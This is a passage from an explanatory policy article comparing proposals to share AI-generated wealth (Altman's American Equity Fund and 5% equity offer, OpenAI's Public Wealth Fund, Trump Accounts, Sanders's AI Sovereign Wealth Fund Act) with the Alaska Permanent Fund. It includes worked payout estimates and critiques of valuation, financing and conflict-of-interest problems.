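Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, preferred a tax. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) argued that AI would push the price of many kinds of work towards zero and that most wealth would then come from companies and land. He proposed an American Equity Fund financed by taxes on both. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, most easily by issuing new shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment in dollars and shares.

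Altman does not mention Alaska in this 2021 essay or in *American Equity*, a 2017 blog post that proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of national income. The payments would start at a few hundred dollars, and all the shares together would eventually reach 10–20% of the economy. The blog post's precedent was the Homestead Acts, which gave farmland to American settlers. The 2021 essay instead drew on Henry George, the 19th-century economist who wanted to tax land because its value comes largely from the community around it. George's reasoning is close to Paine's and to the case for taxing resource rent, but it applies much better to land than to companies, because companies' owners and workers created much of the value the tax would take.

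Altman estimated that the fund could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. His assumptions produce that figure as follows:

1. American companies are worth $50 trillion, and this doubles to $100 trillion.
2. Private land is worth $30 trillion, and this doubles to $60 trillion.
3. The tax makes both 15% less valuable, which leaves $136 trillion.
4. A 2.5% tax on $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion a year.
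5. Divided among 250 million adults, that is $13,600 each.

About $8,500 of this comes from companies and $5,100 from land. Without the doubling, each adult would get half as much, or $6,800.

The 15% fall in value is the weakest assumption. If buyers want a 5% return, land that earns $5 a year in rent sells for $100. Once the tax takes 2.5% of the price every year, the rent has to cover 7.5%, so the price falls by a third, to about $67. If companies also lost a third of their value, the payment would be about $10,700. Investors might accept lower returns, which would make the fall smaller, but 15% looks optimistic for a permanent tax of this size.

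Altman's estimate that the payment could reach $13,500 in ten years depends on faster economic growth, which he expected AI to bring. To ease the transition, he would apply the full 2.5% only after the economy had grown by 50%, which he notes took 13 years before 2019. The estimate also counts all $50 trillion of company value, although smaller companies would be exempt.

The word "fund" is a little misleading here, because the estimate assumes that all of each year's tax is paid out. If the American Equity Fund kept its first $3.4 trillion and paid out 5%, the limit on Alaska's draw, each adult would get $680. Payments would grow with the fund, but they would take many years to approach $13,500. Altman's plan leaves saving to individuals, who could keep or sell their shares but could not sell or borrow against future payments.

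Altman also worried that people would keep voting themselves more money, and suggested a constitutional amendment to protect companies by limiting the tax. Hammond, by contrast, had hoped that voters' self-interest would protect Alaska's fund from politicians.

### Gale's doubts and Altman's reply

Gale discussed the plan with Altman at the 2022 seminar, and they agreed on a good deal, according to GovAI's transcript. Gale loved "the idea of making everybody an owner" and thought Altman was right that the income tax would increasingly fall on wages. But he worried that if the government taxed only companies and land, people would avoid the tax by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Trying to tax everything would be hard to administer, because officials would have to value each person's assets every year, including those that are rarely sold.

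Altman replied that this was why he wanted to tax companies rather than people. A company has a share price, so the government knows what it is worth and can collect the tax in shares. He wasn't concerned about yachts, because they don't grow in value or produce more wealth.

That is a good answer for companies listed on a stock exchange. Private companies have no daily share price, and taxing only listed companies would give those companies a reason to go private. Altman had suggested in his essay that large private companies could let the tax build up until they listed, or eventually settle it in cash. Someone would still have to decide how much they owed. Valuing land poses the same problem, and he proposed using either federal assessors or local valuations that officials would check against actual sales.

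Companies might also move abroad. Altman wanted to tax them according to how much of their revenue came from the United States, and pointed out that they already report revenue by region. Gale thought the international problems could be solved, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. Neither worked out the details, and Altman described himself as "well out of my depth" on economic policy.

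They differed more on whether shares are better than cash. Gale thought the choice would make little difference at first, although people might keep shares longer and build up some wealth. Altman believed owning shares would change how people felt about business. He said someone who received $3,000 in cash might resent Amazon's success, but someone with an Amazon share would be pleased by it. Alaska's experience only partly supports this. Its residents defend their dividend fiercely, but they receive it in cash and have no shares of their own.

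### How the plans compare with Alaska

| Plan | Source of money | Compulsory? | Who gets paid | Does it build a lasting fund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Oil and mineral revenue, mostly from state land | Yes | State residents, including children | Yes |
| Bruenig | Company shares and other assets, partly from new levies | Yes | Adult US citizens | Yes |
| Yang | Mainly a value-added tax | Yes | Adult US citizens | No |
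| Windfall Clause | Extremely large company profits | Only after a company signs | Possibly people worldwide | Undecided |
| American Equity Fund | Yearly tax on large companies and private land | Yes | Adult US citizens | Not on Altman's figures |

Alaska could claim its oil as a landowner, while all of these plans depend on taxing private owners or persuading them to give something up. Taxes are more reliable than persuasion, but governments usually spend the revenue on their own people. An earlier version of *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) accepted that taxation might be better overall, but defended a voluntary promise because it did not need a political majority and could send money abroad. If a few companies in one or two countries earn most of the profits from AI, a national dividend will not help people in other countries whose jobs AI replaces. Altman agreed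 at the seminar that the world would eventually need a global solution, but he had none to offer.

The main text of the 2020 report cites Norway's oil fund as a precedent, not Alaska's, although a note quotes a *Financial Times* column urging Zuckerberg to start a "Facebook Permanent Fund". The report also discusses the physicist Anthony Aguirre's "Sovereign Automation Fund", which comes closer to public ownership. A government or non-profit would acquire shares in AI companies and give people both dividends and votes that they could not sell. O'Keefe and colleagues saw the attraction of sharing control as well as money. But buying large stakes would be extremely expensive, boards could block the purchases, and an American government that simply took the shares might have to compensate their owners. Donated shares would avoid those problems, and Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake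 in AI?* (2026) reports that such donations would seed OpenAI's later Public Wealth Fund.

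## Plans for public shares in AI companies, 2025–2026

OpenAI first described its Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, in a paper proposing policies for an economy with far more capable AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* explains that the fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. It would hold diversified, long-term assets in both AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens.

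This is close to how Alaska invests, but Alaska's constitution also fixes where the money comes from. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI left the financing for policymakers and AI companies to settle. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

### Altman's 5% offer

Altman had been raising the idea of a government stake with the Trump administration since early 2025. Semafor reported that he imagined a hybrid of the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. According to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026), the government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born from 2025 to 2028. Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The money must go into index funds that track the American stock market (White House, *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts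 for America's Kids*, 2025).

It isn't obvious how Trump Accounts would combine with a fund like Alaska's. Alaska's fund belongs to the whole state, nobody can withdraw a share of it, and people born later get the same dividend as everyone else. A Trump Account belongs to one child, who can eventually spend all of it, so the next generation needs new deposits.

Altman proposed that every leading American AI developer give 5% of its equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The *Financial Times* reported the 5% figure in July 2026. OpenAI's share would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. The talks were at an early stage, and none of Google, Meta and Anthropic had indicated that it would join. Altman's American Equity Fund of 2021 would have taken 2.5% of large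 companies' value every year, so a single gift of 5% equals only two years of that tax.

### Trump, Anthropic and the SpaceX gift

In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). He told reporters that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". But the White House did not say how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares towards Trump Accounts (Fortune, 2026).

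The US government already owned 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, whose shares rose by nearly 400% in the following year, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported. But the government got that stake by converting subsidies it had granted under an existing law. A deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress.

Anthropic has written favourably about public ownership but has not offered any shares. Sanders's bill, described below, quotes the company's suggestion of a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior and distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably". Axios reports that a later Anthropic paper supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments in advance instead of welfare payments after they lose income. This plan would give priority to people whose jobs are most exposed to AI,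 whereas Alaska treats recipients equally. Tech Times reported in June that Anthropic was not taking part in OpenAI's plan for donated shares.

About 70% of Americans support making AI companies share stock with a sovereign fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). When polled in 1977, Alaskans showed much less interest in cash payments.

In the most concrete recent step, SpaceX, which owns xAI, voluntarily pledged one share to every active Trump Account on 25 November 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to match the gift (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*). SpaceX shares had closed at $162 in early July (Quartz, 2026), and at that price each child's two shares would be worth $324. The accounts held over $9 billion by 1 December (White House, 2026, *Trump Accounts Top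 $9 Billion*).

### Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wanted a compulsory share ten times Altman's percentage. In June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from any of four activities: running AI data centres, making chips and other equipment for AI, building advanced robots, or developing or selling very large AI models. Gross receipts are counted before costs, so the test includes companies that make no profit, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) noted. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations.

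Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a tax of 50% of each company's stock, which leaves some doubt about how much of each company the public would own. If investors in a company with 100 shares handed over 50 of them, the public would own half the company. If the company instead issued 50 new shares to the government, the public would own 50 out of 150, or a third.

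The bill's text requires the company to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50% afterwards. If the company had 100 shares, it would have to create another 100. Investors would keep their shares, but someone who owned 10 of the original 100 would then own 10 of 200. The company would receive nothing for the new shares, so each old share would lose about half its value.

The summary also misleadingly calls the tax "one-time". Whenever a company later issued shares to investors, or to staff as pay, it would have to give the fund an equal number. If it raised $10 billion from new investors, the fund would still own half the company, including half of the new money, without having contributed anything. The existing private owners would bear that $5 billion cost.

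A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and House, subject to Senate approval, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even if that reduced profits. Alaska's fund has the much simpler goal of earning income.

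Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, on payments to residents or on services such as health care, education and housing. But the bill only authorises this spending, and Congress would still have to approve it, the same weakness that allowed Alaska's politicians to cut the dividend. The bill's findings record how far Alaska's payments have fallen since 2022. The bill would also average the fund's value over only one year, while Alaska uses five, so a fall in AI share prices would reduce the payments sooner.

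Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, Fortune reported. Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).

### What the plans would pay

The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion at current valuations, according to Sanders's summary. The table compares that figure with Alaska's fund and OpenAI's proposed gift, using populations of about 342 million for the United States and 740,000 for Alaska.

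| | Alaska Permanent Fund | Sanders's fund | OpenAI's 5% stake alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $91.9 billion | $7 trillion | $42.6 billion |
| Assets per resident | $124,000 | $20,500 | $125 |
| 5% of that, per year | $6,200 | $1,020 | $6 |

Only about 15% of Alaska's draw goes to the ordinary dividend, so Alaskans receive much less than $6,200 a year each. The $1,020 figure for Sanders's fund is based on residents getting all the money, with none going to the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. If Congress gave residents 15%, each would receive about $150.

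The $7 trillion is probably too high as well. Investors would pay less for companies that had to break themselves up in 90 days, share the proceeds of future fundraising and accept directors with goals other than profit. If valuations fell by a third, the full payment would be about $680.

Altman wants other developers to contribute too, so his plan could pay more than the $6 from OpenAI. But even if every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5%, including the chipmakers, the payment would be only about $100 a year. OpenAI would have to be worth about $137 trillion, 160 times its March valuation, for its stake alone to pay everyone $1,000. Alaska's fund also started very small, but the state added oil money every year, whereas a single gift can grow only through investment returns.

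### Who owns the resource

Alaska held title to the land at Prudhoe Bay before anyone struck oil there, so it could set terms as a landlord. Private investors and employees own most of the AI industry. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries that finance the funds in Norway and Alaska.

Sanders answers that the public has a claim on AI too, because developers trained their models on humanity's books, art, journalism and code, largely without permission or payment. "The foundation of AI is based on the collective knowledge of humanity," he said in his office's statement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

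This argument has some merit, especially for writers and programmers who now compete with models trained on their work, but it is weaker than Alaska's claim to its oil. Widerquist and Howard's user-fee argument depends on oil being gone once a company takes it, whereas a book is still there after a model has trained on it. The training-data argument also doesn't explain why the public should own half of a chipmaker, whose products depend no more on the world's books than a drug company's do. And if AI belongs to humanity, it is hard to see why only Americans should get the money. The argument supports taxing AI developers and perhaps compensating authors, but by itself it doesn't justify a 50% public stake or a national dividend.

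Shareholders would also almost certainly sue for compensation, and the government might still have to pay it even if it called the transfer a tax. Altman's voluntary version avoids this problem, but it can raise only as much as the companies are willing to give.

### Whether AI has a rent to tax

Alaska can take much of the rent from its oil without losing production because an oil company that dislikes the state's terms can't move the oil field. AI developers rely on researchers, software and chips, which can all move, and they need enormous new investment every year.

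The bill blocks the easiest way for an AI company to avoid it, which is to move its legal home abroad. The company would usually still count as American if its former shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. A rule like this can't stop researchers from starting their next company in another country.

A tax on existing shares cannot discourage investments already made, but it would affect new ones, because anyone backing a start-up would know that the fund would take half its shares once its AI receipts passed $200 million. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that the bill would slow innovation. Sanders may not object to that, since he wants the public to "have the ability to slow it down".

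The comparison with oil would be much stronger if a few AI companies earned large profits from market power. Those profits would resemble resource rent, and a government could take a good part of them with little effect on investment. Most AI developers currently lose money, and their shares are valuable because investors expect profits later.

Some critics would wait for AI companies to make profits and tax those in the ordinary way. Axios quoted Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, as saying "JUST. TAX. THEM." Shares have two advantages over a profits tax. Their value rises as soon as investors expect higher profits, and a company can't reduce the public's stake by moving its profits to a low-tax country. These are reasons to own some shares, but they apply equally to a stake much smaller than half.

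### Concentrated shares and scarce cash

Alaska invests its oil revenue in bonds, property and shares from around the world, so its fund no longer depends on the price of oil. Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies at first, and a single crash could hit them all. OpenAI's paper is closer to Alaska's model on diversification, but a fund seeded with 5% stakes would start with the same problem and would have to sell shares to diversify.

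There is a decent case for staying concentrated in AI shares. Many people fear that AI companies will become very rich while other people lose their jobs. AI shares would gain the most if that happened, so they would work better than a broad portfolio as a kind of insurance. However, $1,020 a year may not be much insurance against losing a salary.

Turning the shares into cash is the harder problem. Loss-making companies rarely pay dividends, and fast-growing ones usually reinvest what they earn. Sanders's fund would need $350 billion a year to pay out 5% of its value. If the companies paid dividends of 1%, it would receive $70 billion, or about $205 per person. Alaska never had this problem, because oil companies owe royalties whether or not they make a profit.

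Under the bill, no payout may require the sale of shares, presumably because each sale would also give up votes. Without this rule, the fund could sell some shares each year. If AI shares rose by 10% a year, it could sell 5% of its holding annually and still grow in value. The commission could push companies to pay bigger dividends, but they would then have less to spend on research and data centres.

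### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company would profit from decisions it makes as a regulator. OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request six days before the *Financial Times* reported the talks about a 5% stake, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios points out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in deciding whether to limit a model's release.

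*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits. An investor in both companies told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move". The opinion piece *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argues that ownership under Sanders's plan would give the government a reason never to let the companies fail.

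Voters who received a dividend directly from AI shares would have a reason to oppose safety rules that reduced profits, much as Alaska warned in the *Zobel* case that residents might press for faster drilling. Alaska's diversified investments weaken that incentive.

Sanders sees ownership as a source of control. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, and its board members could put safety ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties to the company. This is a serious reply, but it depends on politically appointed commissioners using the power well, and on Congress tolerating lower payouts when they do. The same argument doesn't help Altman's version, because owning 5% would give the government very little control. The government can already regulate AI companies without owning any of them, and $42.6 billion in shares would create a conflict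 of interest by giving it a financial stake in OpenAI's success.

### Who would bear the losses

According to Sanders's summary, if AI companies fell in value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares and would not be liable for the companies' debts. The fund's shares would lose value like any other shareholder's, and the bill would not make the companies compensate it. If AI shares fell by half, the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion and the yearly payment would drop from $1,020 to about $510. If Congress relied on the money for health care or housing, it would have to cut those services, borrow or raise taxes.

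The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. It would be under more pressure to do so if a collapse also reduced payments to 342 million people.
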